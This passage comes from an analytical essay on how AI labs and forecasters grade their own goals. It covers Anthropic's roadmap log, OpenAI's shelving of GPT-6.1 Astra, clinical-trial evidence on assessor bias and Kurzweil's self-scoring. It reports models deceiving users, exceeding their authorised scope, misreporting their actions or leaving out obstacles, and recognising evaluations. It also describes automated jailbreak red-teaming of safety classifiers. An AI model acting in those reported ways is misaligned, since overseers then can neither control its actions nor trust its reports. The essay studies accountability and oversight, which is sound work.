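Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined those requirements so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended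 spirit.

Anthropic made the change before it reached those higher levels and explained it publicly, which counts in its favour. But the change also made its obligations easier to meet. For example, according to Williams and Freund, the next threshold for automating AI research had been a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Reaching it would have required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, was much harder to reach, and the company no longer promised to make that case.

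By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counted the threshold as crossed if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. This definition is more precise, but readers can follow the 2025 threshold only if Anthropic keeps reporting on that one too.

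Critics objected to the loss of firm commitments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance institute GovAI, worried that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also pointed out that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

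They were still fairly positive overall. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause that let it lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. They thought it better to admit this than to retain a promise the company wouldn't keep. That seems right, but it makes careful grading more important. A company that misses a nonbinding goal suffers mainly embarrassment, and it can avoid even that by deciding afterwards what the goal meant.

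Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making the goals in its roadmap less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, and it keeps past versions of the roadmap online. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, must cover any changes to the roadmap and any missed goals.

### Twelve entries in the log

By 19 October 2026, the update log on Anthropic's roadmap page had twelve entries (Anthropic, 2026). The last column of the table classifies those entries using labels that are not Anthropic's own.

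| Date | Goal | What Anthropic did | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Security "moonshots" | Chose and began two projects | Completed |
| 2 April | Data retention | Finished an internal report | Completed |
| 5 May | Data retention | Decided not to set a further goal | Completed |
| 5 May | Security "moonshots" | Moved a deadline from 15 May to 30 September | Postponed |
| 8 July | Policy roadmap | Counted its Advanced AI Framework as fulfilling the goal | Completed |
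| 10 July | Claude's constitution | Changed the event that starts a 90-day limit | Reworded |
| 29 July | Security "moonshots" | Corrected a mistaken date | Reworded |
| 19 October | Security "moonshots" | Judged both projects "broadly achieved" | Completed |
| 19 October | General security | Added data-centre and platform security | Reworded |
| 19 October | Red-teaming | Reported that its system had matched or beaten outside testers | Completed |
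| 19 October | Claude's constitution | Dropped the goal | Retired |
| 19 October | Policy | Set two new goals to replace the policy roadmap | Replaced |

Some of the completed goals were hard to fail. Anthropic had promised that, after finishing its data retention report, it would publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. It announced on time that it wouldn't, and explained that other internal processes would move the work forward. One of the new policy goals is similar: Anthropic will publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Such a goal commits the company to making a decision, which can be useful, but completing it shows little about safety.

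The roadmap that Anthropic (2026) published in May showed a target of 15 September, which was later corrected to 30 September. Readers could confirm that the earlier date was a mistake, and that the deadline had not been quietly extended, because a log entry on the same page, dated 5 May, already gave the deadline as 30 September.

Even adding items to a list can make a goal easier to meet. For general security, Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. Suppose the list had 20 items and a strong majority meant 75%. A company that completed 14 would fall one short. If it added five easy items and completed them all, it would pass with 19 out of 25, or 76%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its additions for this reason, and it says the added items matter more as it builds its own data centres. It could remove the doubt by grading the original list separately.

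#### Red-teaming: a comparator set beforehand

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI models that block dangerous requests and answers, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It also runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding a *jailbreak*, a way around these safeguards.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier wording, preserves the company's red-teaming goal from February. The goal was to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or exceeded the collective abilities of all its bug bounty participants. Anthropic would judge this by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

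Anthropic announced that it had met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. It had compared an automated system with bounties run between 20 April and 11 September, using eight questions for each of three generations of classifier, or 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

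Luck can't easily explain this result. The 24 pairs aren't independent, because a system that is good at one question will probably do well on it against all three classifiers. But even if each question counts as a single contest, the system came out ahead on all eight. If it were only as good as the best humans, the chance of that would be 0.5^8, or about 0.4%.

Choosing the comparator in February also kept Anthropic from later switching to a weaker one, such as its own system from a year earlier, to make its results look better. Taking the best human submission for each pair sets a demanding standard, because the best submission can come from a different person each time.

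After February, Anthropic still had to choose how to measure "more substantial in aggregate", which could mean the single most harmful jailbreak, the number of different ones or the range of subjects they cover. A comparison of best submissions doesn't show whether the system found as wide a variety of jailbreaks as hundreds of people did. The goal also mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison used only biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic didn't explain in the log how it scored submissions or whether its system had learned from the human ones, though it has promised a longer post.

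The verdict "completed" is therefore reasonable for biological weapons but less certain for chemical weapons. Anthropic could have settled the matter in February by adding one sentence giving the number of questions, the scoring method and the share of pairs its system had to win.

#### Security moonshots: a moved deadline

The moonshots are research projects on protecting Anthropic from the world's best-resourced attackers. The first version of the goal required only that the company choose and begin one to three projects by 1 April. Anthropic chose two and set a new goal for each.

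For the first project, Anthropic would explore what its work would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. "Phase 1", due on 15 May, was an inventory of the components it would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. The second project, due on 30 September, was a prototype of "provable inference", a way to prove that an AI model's output came from a particular set of model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

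On 5 May, ten days before the Phase 1 deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September, extending Phase 1 from 43 days to 181. It said it wanted to put the resources into general security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also disclosed that early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years.

Moving staff to general security may well have been the right decision, since a company shouldn't neglect ordinary security for the sake of an inventory. But nearly every late project is late because people were working on something else, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic couldn't meet the deadline or chose not to. Extending the deadline made the goal easier, and Anthropic very probably knew by then that it would otherwise miss the date. The archive still shows the May deadline but doesn't record whether Anthropic met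 it. A complete entry could have read: "Phase 1, due 15 May: missed. New deadline 30 September, because we moved staff to general security."

In October, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the first project. It had built prototype environments to test how much extreme security would reduce productivity, and made an inventory of the controls it would need. It hadn't focused on physical security.

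The verdict of "broadly achieved" doesn't match the criterion very well. Phase 1 required an inventory and an analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic reported the inventory and built prototypes, which went beyond Phase 1, but didn't say that it had finished the analysis. Physical security was part of the wider project, not Phase 1, so leaving it out may not matter for the deadline. A more informative verdict would separate the parts, such as "inventory done, prototypes ahead of plan, cost and timeline analysis not reported".

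Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which makes it unclear whether any part of the second project was unfinished. It had built a working prototype and begun signing all of its internal model traffic, and the signing caught one harmless fault. In the same entry, Anthropic replaced the term "provable inference" with "inference verification", because there are several ways to be confident about where an output came from and the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

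That is a good technical reason, but Anthropic made the change at the same time as it gave its verdict, and "verification" is a weaker standard than "provable". Anthropic very likely met the goal of building a prototype. But before changing the name, it should have said whether the prototype can prove where an output came from, as the April wording required.

#### Claude's constitution: partly met, then retired

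Anthropic's only goal under the heading of alignment was to check more systematically, by 1 October 2026, whether training followed Claude's constitution. The constitution describes the character and principles the company wants its Claude models to have.

Anthropic reworded part of the goal in July. The February version required it to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In the new version, the 90 days began when Anthropic deployed a model trained on the updated constitution, either internally or publicly. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new wording is clearer, and the company has little reason to publish a draft that it never uses to train a deployed model. But the change can also allow much more time. If Anthropic revised the constitution on 1 March and deployed the resulting model on 1 July, the public update would have been due by 30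 May under a plain reading of the old wording, and by 29 September under the new one.

On 19 October, eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported enough detail for readers to grade the main parts themselves.

| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported | Grade the wording supports |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done | Met, under the July wording |
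| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against it | Ran the check, then stopped running it routinely | Partly met |
| Use interpretability (methods for examining a model's internal workings) in alignment assessments | Used in all recent system cards, the safety documents published with its models | Probably met |
| Thoroughly red-team its arguments that models are aligned | Done, "though not as extensively as we had intended" | Partly met |

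The interpretability grade is only "probably" because the result Anthropic reported doesn't quite match its aim. It had aimed for these methods to reveal something that behavioural tests couldn't, and it reported that they had become an important part of its assessments.

Anthropic stopped the routine data check because it had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later run on a sample of training data also flagged nothing. Dropping the check is sensible if it was redundant, but it may have found nothing because it was weak, since it was meant to catch only serious inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic could tell which is true by planting bad examples in the data and counting how many the check finds.

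Anthropic retired the whole goal because it wanted to spend more time considering which goals are most effective for alignment. That is a reason to set a different goal for 2027, but readers still need to know whether the company met the 2026 goal, and "retired" describes only what will happen to it from now on. By Anthropic's own account, it met some components, so the verdict should be partial fulfilment.

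The retirement leaves the roadmap with no dated alignment goal, although Anthropic has promised to keep updating the public constitution. Some of the work remains in the July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists systematic alignment assessments, with interpretability and red-teaming, among the company's planned safeguards. The October roadmap also includes "upholding Claude's Constitution" among the goals Anthropic expects to have mostly accomplished by the time AI can automate research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. Readers could therefore reasonably wonder whether the retired goal is still in force.

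#### Credit for keeping a log

Anthropic's log is much better than the usual practice in medicine, where articles seldom mention a changed outcome. Every goal dropped from the roadmap between May and October has a dated entry with an explanation, and the archive preserves the old wording. If the company hadn't disclosed it, outsiders would probably never have learned that it had done less red-teaming of its alignment arguments than it intended.

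Anthropic redacts parts of the public version of the roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. Full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps govern the company receive the complete version, so they could check whether the log also covers changes to the redacted parts.

Anthropic promised to grade its progress openly but never defined a fixed set of grades, so "completed" in the log covers both a win in 23 of 24 comparisons and a project that it "broadly achieved". It could fix this without changing any goal by grading each one against its original wording on its original date, and adding a second grade if the wording or date has changed.

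### A standard that blocked a release

Missing a roadmap goal doesn't automatically stop Anthropic from doing anything. OpenAI, by contrast, withheld a model because of its alignment test results. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for instructions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported the actions it had taken.

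OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive, which makes it more believable that the standard was real. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expected cynics to say the announcement was meant to make the technology look powerful, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to news about model safety.

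#### Whether OpenAI had published the bar

OpenAI had published the kinds of test it would use, but apparently not the scores a model needed. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. These closely match the areas in which GPT-6.1 fell short, so a careful reader could have guessed which tests would matter.

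Passages in two other documents show that thresholds of some kind existed, but neither gives a number. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, says the company strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds" after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* of GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that a bad result could stop even the company's own staff from using a model.

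OpenAI's publicly defined thresholds, the "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability in its *Preparedness Framework*, describe how much harm a model could do, not how often it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. The company must have adequate safeguards at each level. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a fuller account of the company's testing, appeared on 18 November, too late to count as a criterion for a decision made in September.

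OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described a looser standard in August, when the company paused some model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had always promised to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment, a condition that nobody outside the company can check against a result.

#### Why the missing number matters

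An unpublished standard can still work, and this one kept OpenAI from publicly releasing a model it considered too deceptive. The problem arises with the next model. OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model while it worked on the failings, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the company's safety findings, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

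GPT-6.2's lapse resembles one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, which had also done worse at reporting on its own actions. The newer model's lapse may have been smaller, or on a different test, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it. But outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the criterion that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI changed the criterion.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also let small declines add up. If a company allows each release to be up to two percentage points more deceptive than the one before, deception could rise by ten points over five releases without any model failing. Comparing every release with the same fixed model prevents this, just as naming the bug bounty participants in advance kept Anthropic from choosing a weaker opponent. The scores still need careful interpretation, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising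 evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so reads similar scores as a sign of decline.

OpenAI might reasonably worry that a published pass mark would encourage its staff to train models until they barely passed. It could avoid this by keeping the test questions secret and publishing only the type of test, the maximum failure rate and the comparator. If even those were too sensitive, it could post a hash of them before testing and reveal them with the result.

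OpenAI could set limits on how often its next model exceeds its authorised scope and how often it misreports its actions, both measured against GPT-6 Astra. If its leadership then decided to release a model that went over either limit, the company would publish the original limit, the score, the date of the decision and the reason.

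## Who decides whether a criterion was met

OpenAI could publish a limit on how often its next model may misreport its actions, but someone would still have to read the model's reports and decide which were wrong. If that person works for the company and knows that one more failure would block the release, they may decide close cases in the company's favor. Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias, because doctors often know which treatment a patient received when they assess that patient.

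### Two assessors, the same patients

The most direct test is to have two people judge the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that had done this for a yes-or-no outcome. Most of the outcomes needed judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

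For each trial, they divided the odds ratio from the unblinded assessments by the one from the blinded assessments. A ratio below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

In the earlier example of outcome switching, a treatment with an odds ratio of 0.80 spared 5.6 of every 100 patients a bad result. Multiplying that odds ratio by 0.64 would raise the apparent benefit to about 16 of every 100.

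Unblinded assessors were lenient with all patients, but more so with those who received the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among those patients, and 18% fewer among the others. But the trials varied widely, and in six of the 21 the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

Very few misjudged patients were enough to produce the bias. In the trials with data on agreement, the two assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and 50 do badly on the old treatment and 44 on the new one. If an assessor wrongly counts six of those 44 as recovered, which is 3% of all 200 patients, the benefit doubles from 6 per hundred to 12.

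An outside reader's agreement with nearly all of a forecaster's verdicts does not show that her scorecard is fair, because the few disagreements might all lean the same way. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reports simulations in which misclassifying about 2% to 6% of patients in a biased way was enough to change the results of real stroke trials. When the errors were random, assessors in one simulated trial of 5,000 patients had to misclassify about 65% of the strokes or other events before the result changed.

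### Why the evidence is mixed

Other comparisons show little or no effect. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 24 studies of how trial design affects results. Its only estimate for subjective yes-or-no outcomes was the 0.64 from Hróbjartsson's team. Pooling four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes gave a ratio of 1.01, or almost no average difference.

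The two figures come from different methods as well as different kinds of outcome, so they don't by themselves show that an assessor's knowledge matters only when the outcome is subjective. The 0.64 comes from comparing two judgements of the same patients, while the 1.01 comes from comparing trials that blinded their assessors with trials that didn't, and those trials may differ in many other ways.

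*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence against a large effect. It compared different trials too, but looked separately at subjective outcomes, in 397 trials. The ratio was again 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. The ratio didn't fall as outcomes became more subjective, though one would expect it to if judgement lets bias in. It was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, but both intervals were wide.

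They suggest that blinding may matter less than people believe, or that comparisons between trials may miss its effect. Unblinded trials being worse run can't easily explain a null result, because that would normally make them look more biased. The team still recommends blinding until someone replicates the study.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled both kinds of evidence for yes-or-no outcomes and rated how much to trust each estimate.

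| Comparison of unblinded and blinded assessors | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the same trials | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |
| Between different trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
| Between different trials, adjusted for other differences | 397 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |

The top row deserves the most weight because the assessors judged the same trials. A ratio of 0.86 would raise the benefit in the earlier example from 5.6 patients per hundred to about 9. The effect is probably smaller than it would be at a ratio of 0.64, but still large enough to turn a near miss into a success.

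There is some evidence that the assessor matters most when the outcome needs judgement. In the trials Hróbjartsson's team studied, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, although chance could explain the difference. Assessors do disagree more when the outcome is more subjective. In the stroke trials Godolphin and colleagues reviewed, local doctors and outside experts agreed about 90% of the time on whether a patient had had a stroke. In one trial, they agreed only 54% of the time on how likely the treatment was to have caused a serious adverse event.

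It matters little who runs a program that counts how many of 100 tasks an AI agent finished, but if the criterion is "broadly achieved", the verdict can depend almost entirely on who gives it.

### Committees that check the verdicts

Large clinical trials often send their outcomes to an adjudication committee, a group of outside experts who judge each case again. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) pooled 47 trials with 275,078 patients and found no average difference between the committees' results and those of local assessors (ratio 1.00, interval 0.97 to 1.04).

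That average mostly reflects 35 trials whose local assessors were already blinded, so the committees had little bias to correct. The other 12 trials are more relevant to self-graded claims.

| Local assessors | Cases the committee judged | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Various | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Unblinded | Cases identified independently of the local assessors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
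| Unblinded | Only cases that the local assessors reported | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

A ratio below 1 means that local assessors favoured the new treatment more than the committee did. Two trials are far too few to settle anything, but the three groups differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). There is also reason to expect a difference, because a committee that sees only reported cases can't find the ones that local assessors missed. Similarly, if a company asks a panel to review only the answers its staff marked as deceptive, the panel can remove false alarms but can't find the deception that staff overlooked.

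Adding a second grader also achieves little if the researchers can choose whose result to publish. Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, studied cancer trials in which everyone knew which drug each patient was taking. Local investigators slightly overestimated how long the drugs kept cancer from progressing (a ratio of 0.95), but not how often tumours shrank (1.00). Both local and central reviewers had judged progression in 149 reports, but only 92 of these gave both results in usable form. The true bias could be greater if the missing trials had the largest disagreements.

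Godolphin and colleagues estimate that committees also cost between about £2,700 and £136,000 per stroke trial, or roughly £2,300 for each outcome corrected. In every stroke trial they reviewed, the conclusion would have been the same without a committee. They think committees may be unnecessary when local assessors are blinded, but more important when assessors aren't.

### What to do when a grader can't be blinded

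In some trials, the person judging the outcome unavoidably knows which treatment the patient received. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) describes how two British trials handled this.

The first trial compared blood transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Each hospital followed one policy, so its doctors knew which policy their patients were under. Doctors normally diagnose further bleeding partly from symptoms, such as vomiting blood, whose severity is open to interpretation. The investigators instead counted only bleeding that someone had seen during an internal examination. This missed a few patients who were too ill to be examined, but it left the doctors much less to interpret.

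The second trial compared two treatments for fluid around the lungs, and the primary outcome was whether a patient needed another drainage procedure. If an X-ray showed that fluid filled at least a third of the space around the lung, the patient's own doctor could order the procedure. Otherwise, the doctor needed the agreement of a colleague who didn't know which treatment the patient had received. If they disagreed, the chief investigator, who also didn't know, decided.

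An AI company could use the same arrangement for the sample question about OpenAI's research intern. When a task has an automatic test that clearly passes or fails, the company's own staff could record the result. The remaining tasks would go to a reader who doesn't know how many tasks the system has completed so far, and so can't tell which verdicts would push it over the threshold.

Kahan and colleagues add that biased evidence can still mislead a blinded judge. If a researcher who knows which treatment the patient received writes the case summary, the wording may bias the committee. For AI systems, the judge should therefore get the complete transcript instead of a summary written by the team that built the model.

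Graders can be hard to keep blinded, even when a study reports that they were. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reviewed 52 recent trials from leading journals. The investigators reported blinded assessors in 44 of the trials, but explained how they maintained the blinding in only 27. In 11 trials, they replaced assessors who had found out a patient's treatment. In others, they asked assessors to guess the treatment. This check is useful but hard to interpret, since an assessor may guess "new treatment" just because the patient is doing well.

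Alignment developers face a similar problem, since training may give a model a recognisable style. A developer could ask her graders to guess which answers came from the trained model, and publish how often they were right. She shouldn't describe the graders as blinded if they guess right 90% of the time.

### Ray Kurzweil's two scores

Forecasts are harder to grade blind, because the grader has to read the prediction and often knows who made it. Even so, outside graders can disagree widely with the forecaster's own grades, as they did over the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

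Kurzweil has given two counts of his successful predictions, 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The second comes from a review he published in 2010, in which he called 115 predictions entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct". Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wasn't satisfied with the ratings he had seen and organised his own. The table uses the figures he reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

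| Graders | What they graded | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, shorter count | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, longer count | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements | 42% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 171 statements | 30% |

For the volunteers, "correct" includes "true" and "weakly true". Armstrong's group judged 46% of the predictions false or weakly false, and the Youtopia group 57%. Each group found the rest, which it judged neither correct nor false, impossible to decide.

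#### How the volunteers graded

Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and graded them on a five-point scale from true to false, according to a companion post also called *Assessing Kurzweil*. The nine made 531 assessments in total. One volunteer made about a third of these by grading all 172 statements, but giving each volunteer equal weight barely changed the result.

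Some of Armstrong's rules favoured Kurzweil. Armstrong allowed two extra years, so a prediction could come true as late as 2011, and he counted trivial predictions in full. When Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional, one volunteer marked the first part false and the second part true.

Another rule that worked against Kurzweil required graders to interpret vague words such as "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, and not to give ambiguous predictions the benefit of the doubt. The rule is sensible, because hindsight makes it easy to find a reading that fits, but Kurzweil would presumably have read his own words more generously.

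#### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil defended his record in a reply to Alex Knapp, who had criticised the predictions in *Forbes*. Robertson reports the reply in *Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were 'unarguably accurate,' he says*.

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. In a defence quoted in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, he argued that a chip with several processing cores contains several computers, so people would exceed a dozen "very soon". The commenter objected that nobody else counts computers that way. A clear definition of "computer" in 1999 would have settled the matter, whichever definition he chose.

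Commenters also raised fairer objections to the volunteers' scores. Some volunteers may not have known that a technology already existed. The volunteers also knew they were grading Kurzweil's predictions, and may have been biased for or against him. Armstrong explains in *Checking Kurzweil's track record* that he thought Kurzweil's identity would be hard to hide, because volunteers would come across his name when they looked up the answers.

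Splitting the predictions differently could also have lowered the score, but it can't explain the whole gap. If one failed prediction became five statements that all depended on it, Kurzweil would count one miss and Armstrong five. But suppose that all 102 predictions in Kurzweil's shorter count were correct, and that each became just one of Armstrong's 172 statements. Even if every other statement was wrong, 102 out of 172, or 59%, would have been correct, while the volunteers found 42%. This assumes that both lists cover the same passages, which may not be exactly true.

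The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points, so outside grading doesn't give a single true score. But even the more generous group's score was 44 points below Kurzweil's lower estimate. Much of that gap must come from how he and the volunteers interpreted the same words. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself.

Armstrong later repeated the exercise with similar rules in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, so the two sets of forecasts could be compared. He divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and recruited new volunteers, who judged more than half of the statements strongly wrong, a considerably worse result than for 2009.

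Other forecasters grade themselves more strictly. The AI Futures Project, for example, reported that progress was running behind its own scenario. But readers can't tell whether forecasters are grading themselves strictly or generously without checking some of the verdicts.

### Six kinds of resolver

A forecaster who doesn't want to grade her own work has several alternatives. They differ most in what happens when somebody disagrees with the verdict.

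| Resolver | How it works | What a critic can do |
|---|---|---|
| The author | She applies her own criterion | Object publicly, but the author decides |
| A named judge | One person, chosen in advance, reads the evidence | Appeal only if the rules allow it |
| A panel | Several people vote or seek agreement | Appeal only if the rules allow it |
| A forecasting platform | Staff apply the question's written rules | Ask staff to correct or annul the verdict |
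| A market with a dispute procedure | Someone proposes a verdict and stakes money on it | Stake money against it and force a vote |
| A language model | It applies written instructions to the evidence | Rerun it, or check the evidence by hand |

When authors judge their own claims, critics have no formal way to overturn the verdict. This was the case when OpenAI announced that it had built a research intern. Using a single outside judge removes the author's conflict of interest, but the result then depends on which judge the author picks. For example, Armstrong himself graded ten randomly chosen Kurzweil predictions and found five at least partly true, while the Youtopia volunteers found 30% of the full list correct.

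A panel reduces this kind of individual error. If three judges each err independently on 10% of cases, the majority will be wrong on only about 3%. The improvement disappears if the judges share a bias, for example because the company that made the claim chose all three for their enthusiasm.

#### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that its experimental AI system had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. Each system solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42.

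The Olympiad's official coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI recruited three former Olympiad medallists, who marked each proof independently and then agreed unanimously on the scores. OpenAI also published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them.

The choice of grader could have mattered because 35 was the cutoff for gold. Losing one point for a gap in an argument would have turned either result into a silver. The coordinators had an official marking scheme listing how many points to take off for each kind of gap, and had applied it to hundreds of students. OpenAI's graders didn't have it, so they couldn't be sure of matching the official standard on a flawed proof. A complete and correct proof leaves much less to judge, so OpenAI's score is easier to trust than one built from partial marks would be.

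Even where the marking was official, the Olympiad's organisers said they couldn't validate the companies' methods, such as how much computing power they used or whether any humans helped. A criterion that includes conditions on methods needs a grader who can inspect how the test was run as well as the answers.

#### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

Under its contracts with OpenAI, Microsoft had certain rights until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board was originally going to decide when that had happened. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that AGI had been achieved. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so.

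Giving the decision to an independent panel was an improvement, because OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to delay it. But the companies' announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel, how the members would vote, or how they would measure "most economically valuable work". Even unbiased experts could disagree for years about what that phrase means. In a workable agreement, each company would have chosen one panel member, and those two would have chosen a third. The agreement would also have named the jobs to test and the share of them that an AI system had to do better than people.

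The panel lost its main financial purpose in April 2026, when the companies changed their agreement so that OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress. A fixed date is a poor measure of AGI, but the companies can tell when it has passed without a panel.

#### An outside judge of "Situational Awareness"

People can also grade a forecast without being asked. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. Two years later, an outside grader divided the essay into eight predictions and judged three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

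The grader also stated what evidence would change each verdict. The prediction marked "wrong" was that openly available models would fade, leaving American companies with a lasting advantage from their secret methods. By mid-2026, the best open models were only about three to six months behind. The grader would change the verdict back to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

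Stating this condition in advance makes it harder for the grader to defend the verdict whatever happens. But the condition is hard to meet. If the gap grew to a year, open models would clearly be losing ground, and the verdict would still be "wrong". Such a strict condition keeps the scorecard from flipping back and forth, but it also makes the first verdict hard to overturn.

The verdict also depends on how the prediction is read. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, he was right. The grader chose a broader reading and said that a careful reader in 2024 would have understood the prediction that way. A commenter argued that the prediction was a miss but not a clear one, because investors evidently still believed that the leading companies had an advantage. The grader conceded that the margin wasn't huge but kept the verdict. Readers could see the argument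 because it was public, but the critic had no power to change the result.

An outside grader can have interests too. This one disclosed running a public scorecard, which benefits from attention, and getting substantial help from Anthropic's Claude in gathering the evidence.

#### Platforms and markets

On Metaculus, staff resolve questions by applying the written rules, and users can point out mistakes in the comments. Staff can also resolve a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the question turns out to be flawed. In both cases, forecasters get no score.

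Annulling a question is fair when someone with no stake in the answer makes the decision. A forecaster who grades her own forecasts could misuse annulment by finding flaws only in the questions she got wrong. She can guard against this by listing the grounds for annulment beforehand and asking someone else to decide whether they apply without seeing her forecast.

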